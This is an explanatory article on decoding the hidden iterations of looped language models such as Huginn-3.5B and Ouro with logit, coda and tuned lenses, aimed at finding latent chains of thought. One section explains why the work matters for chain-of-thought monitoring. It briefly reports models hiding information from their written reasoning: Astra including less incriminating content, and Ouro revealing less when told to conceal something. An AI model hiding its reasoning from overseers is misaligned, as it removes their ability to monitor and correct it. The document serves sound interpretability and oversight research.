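# Decoding the iterations of recurrent-depth language models with logit, coda and tuned lenses

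## Recurrent-depth models and the question of a hidden chain of thought

A recurrent-depth transformer, or looped transformer, is a language model that applies the same layers several times to compute each token (a word or a fragment of a word), whereas an ordinary transformer applies each layer once. Repeating layers adds computation without adding parameters, and developers hope it lets the models reason in steps that never appear as text. To test this, researchers use tools called lenses to translate the model's internal state after each repetition into vocabulary tokens, then check whether the translations, read in order, form a line of reasoning.

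Much of the evidence comes from Huginn-3.5B and the Ouro family of models, which are openly available. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) introduced Huginn-3.5B. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Ouro models, which have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and were built at ByteDance and several universities.

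### From a prompt to a score for every token

Given the prompt "What is (2 * 3) + 1? Answer:", the model first splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which has 65,536 entries in Huginn and 49,152 in Ouro. It then looks up each token in an embedding matrix, which has one row of numbers per vocabulary entry. That row becomes the vector for the token's position, with 5,280 numbers in Huginn and 2,048 in Ouro.

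Layers then update these vectors. A transformer layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward part, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Each part adds its result to the vector it received, so the vector keeps the same number of entries from one layer to the next. A token position's vector after a given layer is its *hidden state*. The hidden state at the last position matters most for what follows, because the model predicts the next token from it.

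The *output head* makes that prediction. It normalises the hidden state, which in both models means dividing the vector by the root mean square of its entries and applying a learned scale (RMSNorm). It then multiplies the result by an unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one column per vocabulary token. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, a study of Huginn, write this as

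$$z = \text{RMSNorm}(s)\,W_U$$

where $s$ is the hidden state and $z$ is a list of scores, or logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. If one sorts the vocabulary by score, a token's place in the list is its *rank*: rank 1 is the top prediction, and rank 65,536 is the bottom of Huginn's list. For the prompt above, a model that can do the sum puts "7" at rank 1.

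The output head works on any vector of the right length, including a hidden state from halfway through the model. Every lens relies on this, but lenses differ in what they do to the state before applying the head.

### Huginn: four layers, many times

Huginn has eight layers in three groups. Two *prelude* layers run once and encode the prompt. Four *core* layers, R1 to R4, run again and again. (Lu and colleagues call each of the four a "recurrent block".) Two *coda* layers run once at the end, just before the output head. One full pass through the core is an *iteration*. With $P$, $R$ and $C$ for prelude, core and coda, and $r$ for the number of iterations, the whole computation is

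$$e = P(x), \qquad s_0 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I), \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}) \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, r, \qquad p = C(s_r)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $e$ its encoded form, and $p$ the probabilities for the next token, so $C$ includes the output head.

Unusually, the state $s_0$ that enters the first iteration is random noise, with no information about the prompt, and the encoded prompt $e$ enters the core at every iteration. This second feature is called *input re-injection*. A matrix takes the previous state and $e$ side by side, 10,560 numbers in all, and maps them back to 5,280 before the core layers run. Geiping and colleagues explain the choice by analogy with gradient descent, which improves a solution through repeated small corrections. Each correction has to use the data again, because if the data entered only at the start, the result would depend on where the procedure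 began. The random start also encourages independence from the starting point, since the model has to learn to reach the same answer from different noise each time.

During training, the number of iterations varied at random around a mean of 32, with most draws below the mean and a few far above it. The training loss, which measures how badly the model predicted the next token, applied only to the output after the last iteration. To save memory, Geiping and colleagues sent gradients (the signals that adjust the weights) back through only the last eight iterations. Training still changed the early iterations, because all iterations share one set of weights. But no gradient directly trained an iteration to prepare a result that the model needed more than eight iterations later, which is relevant when looking for long chains of steps in this model.

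### Ouro: the whole stack, four times

Ouro has no prelude or coda. It sends the embedded prompt through its entire stack of layers, 24 in the smaller model and 48 in the larger, then feeds the output back through the same stack three more times. Each pass is an iteration, though Ouro's builders call it a loop. The prompt's embeddings are not re-injected after the first pass. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) calls this design a "carry loop", because the looped state alone carries the prompt forward, and calls Huginn's design a "re-read loop".

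The larger difference is in the training. Ouro applies its output head after every loop, and the loss covers all of those predictions, an arrangement known as *per-loop supervision*. A small additional component, the exit gate, estimates at each loop the probability that the model should stop there. For one predicted token the objective is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{4} p(t \mid x)\,\ell^{(t)} \;-\; \beta\, H(p)$$

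where $\ell^{(t)}$ is the ordinary next-token loss for the prediction after loop $t$, and $p(t \mid x)$ is the gate's probability of stopping at that loop. $H(p)$ is the entropy of those probabilities, a measure of how evenly they spread over the loops, and $\beta$ sets its weight. Without the entropy term, Zhu and colleagues argue, training feeds on itself: later loops predict better, so the gate favours them, so they receive more training, until the gate always picks the last loop.

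Zhu and colleagues began training with eight loops, but the loss spiked and oscillated, so they cut the count to four. They made the larger model by duplicating the 24 layers they had already trained. They later fine-tuned both sizes into "Thinking" versions, which write out long reasoning before they answer. A looped model can therefore still reason in writing. The loops run within the computation of each token, and the written text accumulates as the model produces more tokens.

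Counting *unrolled layers*, that is, every execution of a layer, helps compare recurrent-depth models with ordinary ones. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) gives the general rule: layers outside the repetition, plus layers inside it times the number of iterations. Lu and colleagues ran Huginn for 16 iterations in their decoding experiments, so it had 2 + 4×16 + 2 = 68 unrolled layers. R1 runs at unrolled layers 3, 7, 11 and so on up to 63, and R4 at 6, 10, 14 and so on up to 66.

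| | Huginn-3.5B | Ouro-1.4B | Ouro-2.6B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layers that run once | 2 before, 2 after | none | none |
| Layers that repeat | 4 | 24 | 48 |
| Iterations in training | random, mean 32 | 4, after a start at 8 | 4, after a start at 8 |
| Where the prompt enters | every iteration | the first loop only | the first loop only |
| Where the loss applies | after the last iteration | after every loop | after every loop |
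| Unrolled layers | 68 at 16 iterations, 132 at 32 | 96 | 192 |

An iteration therefore involves very different amounts of computation in the two models. One loop of Ouro-2.6B contains as many layers as twelve iterations of Huginn. A short calculation could start and finish within a single Ouro loop, and someone who looked only at the states between loops would then see the answer but not the intermediate steps.

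### Three accounts of what the iterations do

Running more iterations made Huginn more accurate on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. When Geiping and colleagues also let it write out its working, it solved none of the problems after one iteration and at least a third after 32. This improvement does not show how the extra computation is organised, and at least three accounts could explain it.

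The most ambitious is a *latent chain of thought*, a sequence of intermediate results that the model computes in its hidden states, using each to obtain the next. In a written chain of thought, the model puts the intermediate results down as text and reads them back. A latent chain requires the model to compute the results in order and use them, so an intermediate result that appears early but plays no part in reaching the answer does not qualify.

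Lu and colleagues contrast this with *gradual refinement*, in which the model forms one guess at the answer early on and sharpens it over the remaining iterations. They chose this alternative because ordinary transformers often look this way under a lens, with a coarse prediction in the early layers that steadily approaches the final one.

The remaining account is *parallel computation*, in which the model works on several parts of the problem, or several candidate answers, at the same time and merges them, so there are no ordered steps to recover. Geiping and colleagues hoped for something like this, writing that reasoning in a space of thousands of dimensions might explore many directions at once "instead of linear thinking".

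A model could compute (2×3)+1 through a latent chain of thought, by refinement, or in parallel. With a latent chain of thought, it would compute 6 in an early iteration and use that 6 in a later one to get 7. With refinement, it would start with a rough answer, perhaps 8, and correct it to 7. In parallel, it would use all three numbers and both operations together, without having to compute 6 first.

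Lu and colleagues predict from this contrast that, if the model reasons in steps, the token "6" should climb towards rank 1 first and "7" should follow after a delay. This test is reasonable, but it can give both false negatives and false positives. The hidden state might contain the 6 in a form that the output head does not translate into the token "6", or "6" might climb early merely because it is a small number, like the other plausible answers. The model might also take a shortcut, recalling or guessing the answer without any working. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) treats an unusually early commitment to the correct value as a sign of such a shortcut. A model also need not do the same thing for every token. It could take two ordered steps in its first few iterations and use the rest for refinement.

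Papers on this subject do not always distinguish the three accounts. Zhu and colleagues describe the hidden states of looped models as a latent chain of thought that "progressively refines the representation", which combines two of them. Under the stricter definition, a model that only refines a guess has no latent chain of thought, however many iterations it runs.

Training does not settle the matter either. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026), a study of how looped transformers divide work among their loops, points out that a loss on only the final answer does not require any particular sequence of intermediate steps. Huginn is trained with such a loss. Ouro's per-loop loss constrains the intermediate states more and somewhat discourages visible steps. At "Answer:", the correct next token is "7" after loop 1 just as it is after loop 4, so the loss penalizes a loop that ends with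 "6" at rank 1. Per-loop supervision should therefore make the state at the end of each loop easy to decode, but also make it look like a guess at the answer. Any intermediate result would have to sit in the layers inside a loop, or in parts of the state that have little influence on the top prediction.

### Why it matters whether anyone can read the iterations

Models write out their reasoning because they can do only a limited amount of it in a single pass through their layers. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that they do part of a problem, note the result on a "scratchpad", and feed the note back in. People can read the scratchpad too, and AI companies monitor it for signs that a model is about to do something unauthorised. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call this a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety in *Chain of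 Thought Monitorability*, a paper with authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute.

It is fragile partly because a model may not need to write out every step of its reasoning. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a construction in which one written token stands for a run of consecutive steps, while the steps in between stay in the recurrent state. The length of the visible reasoning then no longer measures how much reasoning the model did.

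The concern became public in September 2026, when The Information reported that OpenAI had built recurrent depth into part of its Astra model. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future…* (Kahn, 2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) nevertheless reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading that reasoning.

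It is unclear how much of this is due to looping. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language-model architectures, objects that reusing layers does not in itself suppress written reasoning but adds hidden computation before each token, as extra ordinary layers would. That comparison seems right, since a 32-layer stack run twice has the same number of unrolled layers as a 64-layer stack run once. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that looped models in general are harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth, although extra loops in Ouro did reduce how much its written reasoning revealed on some tasks when the prompt told it to hide something. Looping does make the hidden computation easier to increase, because an operator can raise Huginn's iteration count at run time without adding parameters. The relevant quantity is therefore what Redwood Research's *An operationalization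 of opaque serial depth* tries to measure, the amount of step-by-step computation a model can do without writing any of it out.

Overseers cannot directly read the computation in a recurrent-depth model's iterations, because each hidden state is a list of numbers (5,280 in Huginn) that a person cannot interpret without a tool. If the iterations hold a latent chain of thought and a lens can decode it, a monitor could log the decoded tokens, such as "6" and then "7", next to the written text and recover part of the reasoning that the text omits. This record would still be less detailed than a written chain of thought, because it would have a few candidate tokens per iteration instead of whole sentences.

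## How each lens turns a hidden state into words

A lens converts the hidden state at a given iteration into vocabulary tokens, such as "6". The logit lens applies the output head directly, the coda lens first runs Huginn's last two layers, and the tuned lens first applies a trained map. The Jacobian lens, a later alternative, computes its map from the model's average derivatives. The choice of lens can change the decoded tokens. For example, Lu and colleagues decoded a single Huginn state into unrelated words with one lens and into digits with another.

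### The logit lens applies the output head early

The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, introduced the logit lens on GPT-2, an ordinary transformer. It takes the hidden state $h$ after any layer and treats that layer as if it were the last:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h) = \text{RMSNorm}(h)\,W_U$$

(GPT-2 itself uses LayerNorm, a close relative of RMSNorm.) Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, spell out what this omits. In an ordinary transformer each layer $\ell$ adds an update $F_\ell$ to the state, so the model's final logits are exactly

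$$\text{Norm}\Big[h_\ell + \sum_{\ell'=\ell}^{L} F_{\ell'}(h_{\ell'})\Big]\,W_U$$

The logit lens sets the whole sum to zero. It therefore assumes that the state is already in the coordinates the output head takes as input, and that the remaining layers only adjust it.

The logit lens worked well on GPT-2. Early layers decoded to nonsense or to words of roughly the right kind, and by the middle of the network the top tokens were often close to the final prediction. For example, after the text "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early layer decoded to "oreceptor" and later layers decoded to the correct "oregressive".

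nostalgebraist also found a case where the logit lens showed nothing until very late. The prompt used the word "plasma" in one sentence and set up a repetition in the next, and the model correctly predicted "plasma" again. But the word ranked poorly at the position of the prediction until the last few layers, even though it stood in the prompt all along. The same thing could happen with arithmetic. In "What is (2 * 3) + 1? Answer:", the model could compute 6 at the closing bracket, where it has already received "2 * 3", and fetch it by attention much later. A lens on the last position, which is where Lu and colleagues looked, would then miss the 6 for as long as it stayed at the bracket.

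### A rotated state decodes to the wrong word

The assumption about coordinates can fail without changing the model's output. As nostalgebraist pointed out, a model could rotate its hidden state at every layer, undo the rotation inside the next layer, and compute exactly what it did before. The intermediate states would keep all their information, but the output head could no longer decode them correctly.

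For example, suppose a model has two-number states and three tokens, with unembedding vectors "6" = (1, 0), "7" = (0, 1) and "the" = (−1, −1), and the state is (2, 1). The root mean square of the state's entries is $\sqrt{(4+1)/2} \approx 1.58$, so RMSNorm (with its learned scale set to 1) turns the state into (1.26, 0.63). Multiplying by the unembedding vectors gives logits of 1.26 for "6", 0.63 for "7" and −1.90 for "the", and the softmax gives "6" a probability of about 0.64.

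Now rotate the state by a quarter turn, to (−1, 2). A later layer that expected the rotation could still recover everything, but the logit lens gives a different answer:

| State | After RMSNorm | "6" | "7" | "the" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 1) | (1.26, 0.63) | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.03 |
| (−1, 2) | (−0.63, 1.26) | 0.12 | 0.77 | 0.12 |

The wrong reading is more confident than the right one, and "7" looks like a perfectly sensible thing to find in an arithmetic problem. So neither a high probability nor a plausible token shows that a lens suits the state. What would help is a translator that undoes the rotation before the output head:

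$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A\begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

This restores "6" at 0.64.

There is some reason to expect ordinary transformers not to rotate their states. Each layer adds to its input, so keeping the same coordinates is easier to learn than changing them. nostalgebraist suggested that weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, also favours many small changes over a few large ones.

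Huginn gives less assurance. Geiping and colleagues found that they needed extra normalisation to train the recurrence at scale, so each layer normalises the sum after adding its update:

$$\hat{x} = n_2\big(x + \text{Attn}(n_1(x))\big), \qquad x' = n_4\big(\hat{x} + \text{MLP}(n_3(\hat{x}))\big)$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the states before and after the layer, MLP is its feed-forward part, and $n_1$ to $n_4$ are normalisations. The sum that justifies the logit lens no longer holds exactly. Belrose and colleagues note that the logit and tuned lenses mainly suit the common pre-LN design, which normalises only the input to each part. Huginn also uses a learned matrix to merge the old state with the re-injected prompt between R4 and the next iteration's R1. That matrix can rotate the state on every pass, so the architecture doesn't require R4 to use the same coordinates as R1.

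### The coda lens stops the model early

Lu and colleagues had a ready-made decoder in Huginn's two coda layers. Their coda lens is

$$\text{CodaLens}(h) = \text{RMSNorm}\big(C(\text{RMSNorm}(h))\big)\,W_U$$

where $C$ now means the two coda layers alone, without the output head. The inner normalisation is there because Huginn normalises the state at the end of each iteration, before the coda receives it.

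Applied after R4, the coda lens does exactly what the model does when it finishes. After its last iteration, Huginn normalises the output of R4, runs the coda and applies the head. Decoding R4 at iteration 5 of a 16-iteration run therefore gives the same probabilities as running the model for only 5 iterations from the same starting noise. This requires no assumption about coordinates, and the result shows what the model would answer if it had to stop there.

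The coda's output at an intermediate iteration is somewhat trustworthy because training varied the number of iterations, so the coda learned to decode states from many stopping points. Very early stops were rare, however. The sampling formula that Geiping and colleagues give implies that about 1.5% of training draws had eight iterations or fewer, and roughly one in a thousand had four or fewer. One in a thousand of the 800 billion training tokens is still hundreds of millions, but the coda was trained much less on the first few iterations than on the twentieth.

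A decoding method from Apple suggests that even the earliest exit carries usable information. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free*, decode the state after the first iteration, giving logits $z_1$, and push the final logits $z_R$ further away from them:

$$z' = z_R + \omega\,(z_R - z_1)$$

The contrast strength $\omega$ grows when the model's two most likely tokens are close in probability. With 32 iterations, adding the contrast raised Huginn's score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 23.2% to 28.7%. An arbitrary $z_1$ would probably not produce this gain, which suggests that the first iteration yields a weak prediction of the same next token, although it does not show what else the state contains. Without the contrast, stopping at 16 iterations instead of 32 lowered Huginn's HumanEval score only from 23.2% to 20.1% and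 left its score on the multiple-choice test MMLU at 33.5%.

Of the four core layers, the early-exit argument covers only R4, because the coda received only R4's output during training. It never learned to handle the outputs of R1, R2 or R3, which may use different coordinates. It will still turn them into a ranked list of 65,536 tokens, as it would any 5,280 numbers. If no digits appear near the top of R1's list, the most likely explanation may be that the coda does not fit R1's states, so the result is weak evidence about whether R1 holds a number.

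Even after R4, the coda lens can show something the state doesn't contain. The coda layers are full transformer layers with attention, so they can bring in information from earlier positions and compute with it. Suppose the last position holds a 6 after some iteration, and the "+ 1" is still available from earlier in the prompt. Two layers might be enough to finish the sum, and the coda lens would then show "7" although the state held "6". The coda lens is therefore a better guide to what the model would output now than to what is in the state.

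Ouro is supervised at every loop during training, so the plain logit lens gives the model's early-exit prediction at the end of each loop without a coda. In the middle of a loop, the lens again depends on the coordinates matching.

### The tuned lens learns a translation

Researchers developed the tuned lens because the logit lens failed on some ordinary transformers. In 2021, nostalgebraist found that the logit lens extracted little from the GPT-Neo models, and tried keeping the model's last layer in the decoder, an idea close to the coda lens. This helped only partly. Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions from that version before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. With BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens often ranked the input token first, instead of a plausible next word, in more than half of the layers.

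The logit lens can also systematically favour some tokens. Over a large body of text, an unbiased lens should give each token about the same average probability as the final layer does. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens's average probabilities differed from the final layer's by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final predictions of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differed by only 0.0068 bits.

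Belrose and colleagues traced the trouble to two causes. The updates that the logit lens drops may be far from zero on average, which leaves a constant offset missing. And states from different layers vary along different directions, with a few entries sometimes dominating the rest, so the head "might 'misinterpret' earlier representations". Their remedy for the offset is a learned vector $b$, and their remedy for the change of directions is a learned matrix $A$:

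$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h) = \text{RMSNorm}(A_\ell h + b_\ell)\,W_U$$

Together $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ form the *translator* for layer $\ell$. It starts as the identity, so that before training the tuned lens is the logit lens. The model stays frozen, and training adjusts only the translator, to minimise the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's final prediction $p$ and the reading $q$:

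$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The sum runs over the vocabulary and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. In the rotation example, if the model's final prediction were the upper row of the table and the logit lens gave the lower row, the divergence would be about 1.1 bits. The translator that undoes the rotation reduces the divergence to zero.

The translator is trained to match the model's own prediction rather than the correct next token. Belrose and colleagues chose this target so that training would not reward the translator for learning facts about language that the model lacks. Training took 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each.

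Across models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens had less bias than the logit lens and predicted the next token better from intermediate layers. A translator fitted to one layer usually worked only slightly less well on nearby layers. A translator fitted to LLaMA 13B also worked nearly as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, as one fitted to Vicuna directly. A lens fitted to the base Ouro models might likewise work on the Thinking versions, but this would need testing.

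The tuned lens's better predictions did not help in every task. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM MICROSCOPE*, used features from both lenses, such as the rank of the output token at each layer, to predict whether a model's answer to a factual question was correct. On the three Llama models where they could compare the two, the tuned lens did no better than the logit lens. For LLaMA 3 8B on trivia questions, the classifier scored 0.782 with the tuned lens and 0.790 with the logit lens, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

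### Training towards the final answer can hide the steps before it

A more serious drawback for anyone looking for a latent chain of thought is that the tuned lens can learn to replace intermediate results with the model's final prediction. Suppose that the state after some iteration is (2, 1) and has not been rotated. The logit lens correctly gives the intermediate result, "6", while the model's final prediction is "7". Training penalises the translator whenever it gives "6" in such a case. A quarter turn from (2, 1) to (−1, 2) would lower the loss by producing "7" with probability 0.77, but it would also hide the intermediate result. The loss rewards this jump to the answer as much as it rewards correcting the coordinates.

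The tuned lens's translator is an affine map that is the same for every prompt, so it cannot in general add 1 in one problem and 4 in another. It can, however, amplify any early trace of the final answer and suppress whatever competes with it. Under a tuned lens, "7" should therefore appear earlier and "6" should rank lower than under a logit lens in matching coordinates. Fitting the translator on arithmetic problems in which one result regularly precedes another gives it more opportunity to learn to jump from the first result to the second. General text reduces that risk but provides fewer examples of the states of interest.

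*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, warns that the tuned lens's learned maps may obscure intermediate steps. As evidence, it cites results from the developers of the Jacobian lens, in which the tuned lens skipped more of the intermediate computation than the logit lens did. The same caution applies to tuned-lens studies of CODI, a model trained to reason in continuous vectors.

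A tuned lens's training favors the final answer, "7", so if the lens shows the intermediate result, "6", first, the finding is more persuasive than the same order under a neutral decoder. If it shows only "7", the state may still contain the intermediate result. The coda lens has a similar bias, since Huginn's training fitted the coda to predict the next token. The coda's two full layers can also do more to complete a calculation than the tuned lens's affine map can.

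Token ranks need careful interpretation because the KL divergence weights each token by its probability in the final prediction. When the final prediction gives "7" nearly all the probability, the loss barely constrains whether "6" ranks 5th or 500th in the reading. Two translators could therefore match the final predictions equally well but rank an intermediate result differently.

A rank trajectory from a single tuned lens could partly reflect which translator the training happened to produce. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary tuned lens on GPT-2 Small with a differently structured one that had the same number of parameters. The two were almost equally close to the model's final predictions, with average divergences of 0.543 and 0.539, but their token rankings agreed only moderately, with a Kendall's τ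 of 0.57 (1 means identical order and 0 means no relation).

### Recording and fitting on a looped model

Software usually records hidden states with hooks, small functions that run each time a layer finishes and store its output under the layer's name. This works when every layer runs once, but in a looped model each run of a layer overwrites the output stored from the previous run. Wang and Reid point out in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) that a standard recorder therefore keeps only the final iteration and gives no error message.

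Their solution is to give every unrolled layer its own hook, which responds only to its assigned run. They number the states from zero. In Ouro-2.6B, layer $i$ of loop $k$ is number $48k + i$, and in Huginn, core layer $i$ of iteration $k$ is number $2 + 4k + i$. (Lu and colleagues count from one, so their layer 3, the first run of R1, is number 2 here.)

Wang and Reid also describe useful checks. Successive runs of one layer should produce different states, and decoding the last state should reproduce the model's logits exactly. Because Huginn starts from a random state, if a researcher records hidden states in one run and takes the final predictions from another with different noise, the translator learns to match the output of a different computation. Fixing the random seed prevents this.

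Fitting a tuned lens to a recurrent-depth model requires choosing whether each unrolled layer gets its own translator or all iterations of a layer share one, a choice that does not arise for ordinary models. Separate translators can follow changes in coordinates over the iterations. But if the reading changes from "6" at iteration 3 to "7" at iteration 4, the states may have changed or the translators may simply differ. With a shared translator, any change in the reading must come from the state, so readings are easier to compare across iterations. However, the shared translator must compromise between early states, which are far from the final prediction, and late ones, which are close to it.

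Whether iterations can safely share a translator is an empirical question. With Jacobian lenses on Huginn, Wang and Reid found that a map fitted at one iteration transfers almost perfectly to another if the target moves with the iteration. When they fixed the target at Ouro's final output, maps from the same layer in different loops were no more alike than maps from layers in general. A tuned lens also has a fixed target, so the Huginn result may not hold for it. Belrose and colleagues' *transfer penalty* provides a direct test by measuring how much worse a translator's predictions become when it is applied to the states of another iteration. Alternatively, each translator could be trained on the early-exit prediction of its own iteration instead of the final prediction. That would keep the distance to the target constant and make the translator less likely to predict answers the model has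 yet to reach.

Sharing translators also greatly reduces the number of parameters. If each state has $d$ numbers, a full translator has $d^2 + d$ parameters, or 27.9 million for Huginn. A separate translator for each of the 64 core states in a 16-iteration run would bring the total to 1.78 billion, more than the roughly 1.5 billion parameters in the core.

Low-rank lenses are another way to cut this. Pettyjohn and colleagues call their version OmniLens and restrict the translator's matrix to the identity plus a small correction:

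$$A = I + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,B D$$

$B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $D$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. (Here $r$ is the rank of the correction, not a number of iterations or a token's place in a list.) With the offset $b$, each translator has $2dr + d$ parameters. For the looped models, at $r = 64$, the totals would be:

| Translators | Full matrix | Rank 64 |
| --- | --- | --- |
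| Huginn, one per core state (64) | 1.78 billion | 44 million |
| Huginn, one per core layer, shared (4) | 112 million | 2.7 million |
| Ouro-2.6B, one per unrolled layer (192) | 806 million | 51 million |
| Ouro-2.6B, one per layer, shared (48) | 201 million | 13 million |

Pettyjohn and colleagues fitted 482 such lenses to the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.3, so Huginn and Ouro are not too large for this method. But the approximation is least accurate for early states, where an intermediate result might first appear. On GPT-2 Small, a rank-64 lens chose the same top token as a full tuned lens 89% of the time at the last layer but only 57% at the first.

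One way to save memory when training a tuned lens is to compute the loss only over the tokens that the final prediction ranks highest, for example the top 256. This would be a poor choice for studying a recurrent model's iterations, because an intermediate result outside that set would have no influence on the training. A variant that also samples from the remaining tokens avoids this problem.

A search in December 2026 found no published tuned lens for Huginn or Ouro. Wang and Reid describe earlier decoding work on these models as using only fixed decoders, such as the logit and coda lenses, and they contribute a Jacobian lens. The lack of a tuned lens matters most for R1, R2 and R3 in Huginn and for the layers inside an Ouro loop, because the models' training never fitted a decoder to those states. For now, logit lens readings of those states are made without a trained translator to correct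 their coordinates.

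## Why Huginn's four core layers decode differently

In July 2025, Lu and colleagues decoded every layer of Huginn with both the logit lens and the coda lens. The two lenses gave almost opposite results for which core layers hold numbers.

Lu and colleagues tested Huginn on 100 arithmetic questions. Each prompt began with an instruction to return only the final answer, followed by four examples, such as "What is (9 + 8) * 2?" with the answer 34. This discouraged the model from writing out its working, so it had to do any calculation before the first token of its answer. They ran 16 iterations, decoded the hidden state at the last position after each of the 68 unrolled layers, and averaged the rank of the final answer token over the questions.

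The average rank jumps up and down with every iteration, whereas it would fall smoothly if each layer slightly improved on the previous layer's prediction. Under the logit lens, R1, R2 and R3 decode mostly to numbers, and R4 decodes to almost none. Under the coda lens, R4 decodes almost entirely to numbers, and R1 and R2 decode to almost none.

### The same states under both lenses

Lu and colleagues list the top five tokens for three example questions after iterations 1, 8 and 16. For one question, the lists after iteration 8 are:

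| Layer | Logit lens | Coda lens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R1 | 3, gre, 5, 2, 1 | answer, answering, spa, Answers, answers |
| R2 | 3, 5, 2, gre, 8 | answer, answering, answers, Answers, greeting |
| R3 | 3, 2, 8, 5, 1 | Answer, an end-of-turn marker, answer, 3, 8 |
| R4 | weekend, TED, 得, uru, gre | 1, 4, 2, 8, 6 |

The logit lens turns R4's state into "weekend" and fragments of words, while the coda lens turns it into five digits. Each cell below counts the number tokens in the lists for all three questions, out of a possible 15:

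| Layer | Logit lens, iteration 1 | 8 | 16 | Coda lens, iteration 1 | 8 | 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R2 | 0 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R3 | 0 | 12 | 13 | 0 | 6 | 13 |
| R4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 14 |

After one iteration, neither lens decodes a number from any of the four layers. The logit lens gives spaces, tabs and formatting marks for R1 to R3, and words like "heavier" and "colleges" for R4. The coda lens gives "plasma" and "sounds" for R1, and a minus sign, "Question", "Your", "Answer" and "The" for R4. These lists are almost identical for all three questions, so they contain no information about the particular sum. The minus sign is still a sensible guess, because three of the four worked examples have negative answers. The model may have inferred the format of the answer by this point, but not its content. By iteration 8 the lists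 differ from question to question.

A lens can put numbers at the top of its list without ranking the model's own answer first. The coda lens on R4 after the last iteration gives the model's actual output, and its top tokens show that the model's three answers began with 1, 6 and 6. One layer earlier, at R3, the logit lens ranked 2, 3 and 5 first and the model's eventual choices fourth, third and fourth. The logit lens also favours certain digits whatever the question. Of the 18 lists for R1 to R3 after iterations 8 and 16, all contain "3" and 17 contain "5". This looks like the bias that Belrose and colleagues measured in ordinary models.

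A good average rank can therefore be weak evidence that a state encodes the correct answer. Suppose a state encodes only that the next token is a digit, and the lens ranks the ten digits in the top ten in random order. A single-digit answer would then have an average rank of 5.5 out of 65,536.

The coda lens's lists for R1 and R2 consist largely of forms of the word "answer", and the prompt ends with "Answer:". R1 runs immediately after the model re-injects the encoded prompt, so the coda may be turning that part of the state back into a word from the prompt. If so, the lists are better evidence of what the coda does with unfamiliar input than of whether R1 and R2 hold a number.

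R4's coda-lens and logit-lens lists differ most in how they change over time. Between iterations 8 and 16, 14 of the 15 coda-lens tokens stay the same, though sometimes in a different order, compared with at most two of the 15 logit-lens tokens. Both lenses decode the same two states, so the state can't have changed completely in ways that affect the model's output. The logit-lens list probably changes because the output head gives thousands of tokens very similar scores when applied directly to R4, so small changes in the state change which tokens rank highest.

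### Where the output of R4 goes

Lu and colleagues suggest that R4 decodes differently because its output has to serve both the next iteration and the coda. The outputs of R1, R2 and R3 go only to the next core layer.

There is good evidence that R4's output suits the coda. Some of it comes from a second version of the decoding method by Liu and colleagues, which combines hidden states instead of logits. With $h_1$ for the state at the end of the first iteration and $h_R$ for the state at the end of the last, it feeds the coda

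$$h' = h_R + \omega\,(h_R - h_1)$$

where $\omega$ is a fixed strength. With 32 iterations this raised Huginn's score on HumanEval from 22.6% to 31.7%, a larger gain than combining the logits gave. Extrapolating along the line between two states should help only if both use roughly the same coordinates, and if the coda can handle points on that line. So R4's output probably keeps much the same format from the first iteration to the last.

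The coda also seems to do much of the conversion from states to token scores. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) counted the neurons in each layer whose output weights directly raise or lower the scores of particular tokens. In looped models with a coda, these neurons tend to be in the coda rather than in the repeated layers. R4 can therefore produce a state that the output head cannot decode, because the coda's two layers will convert it first.

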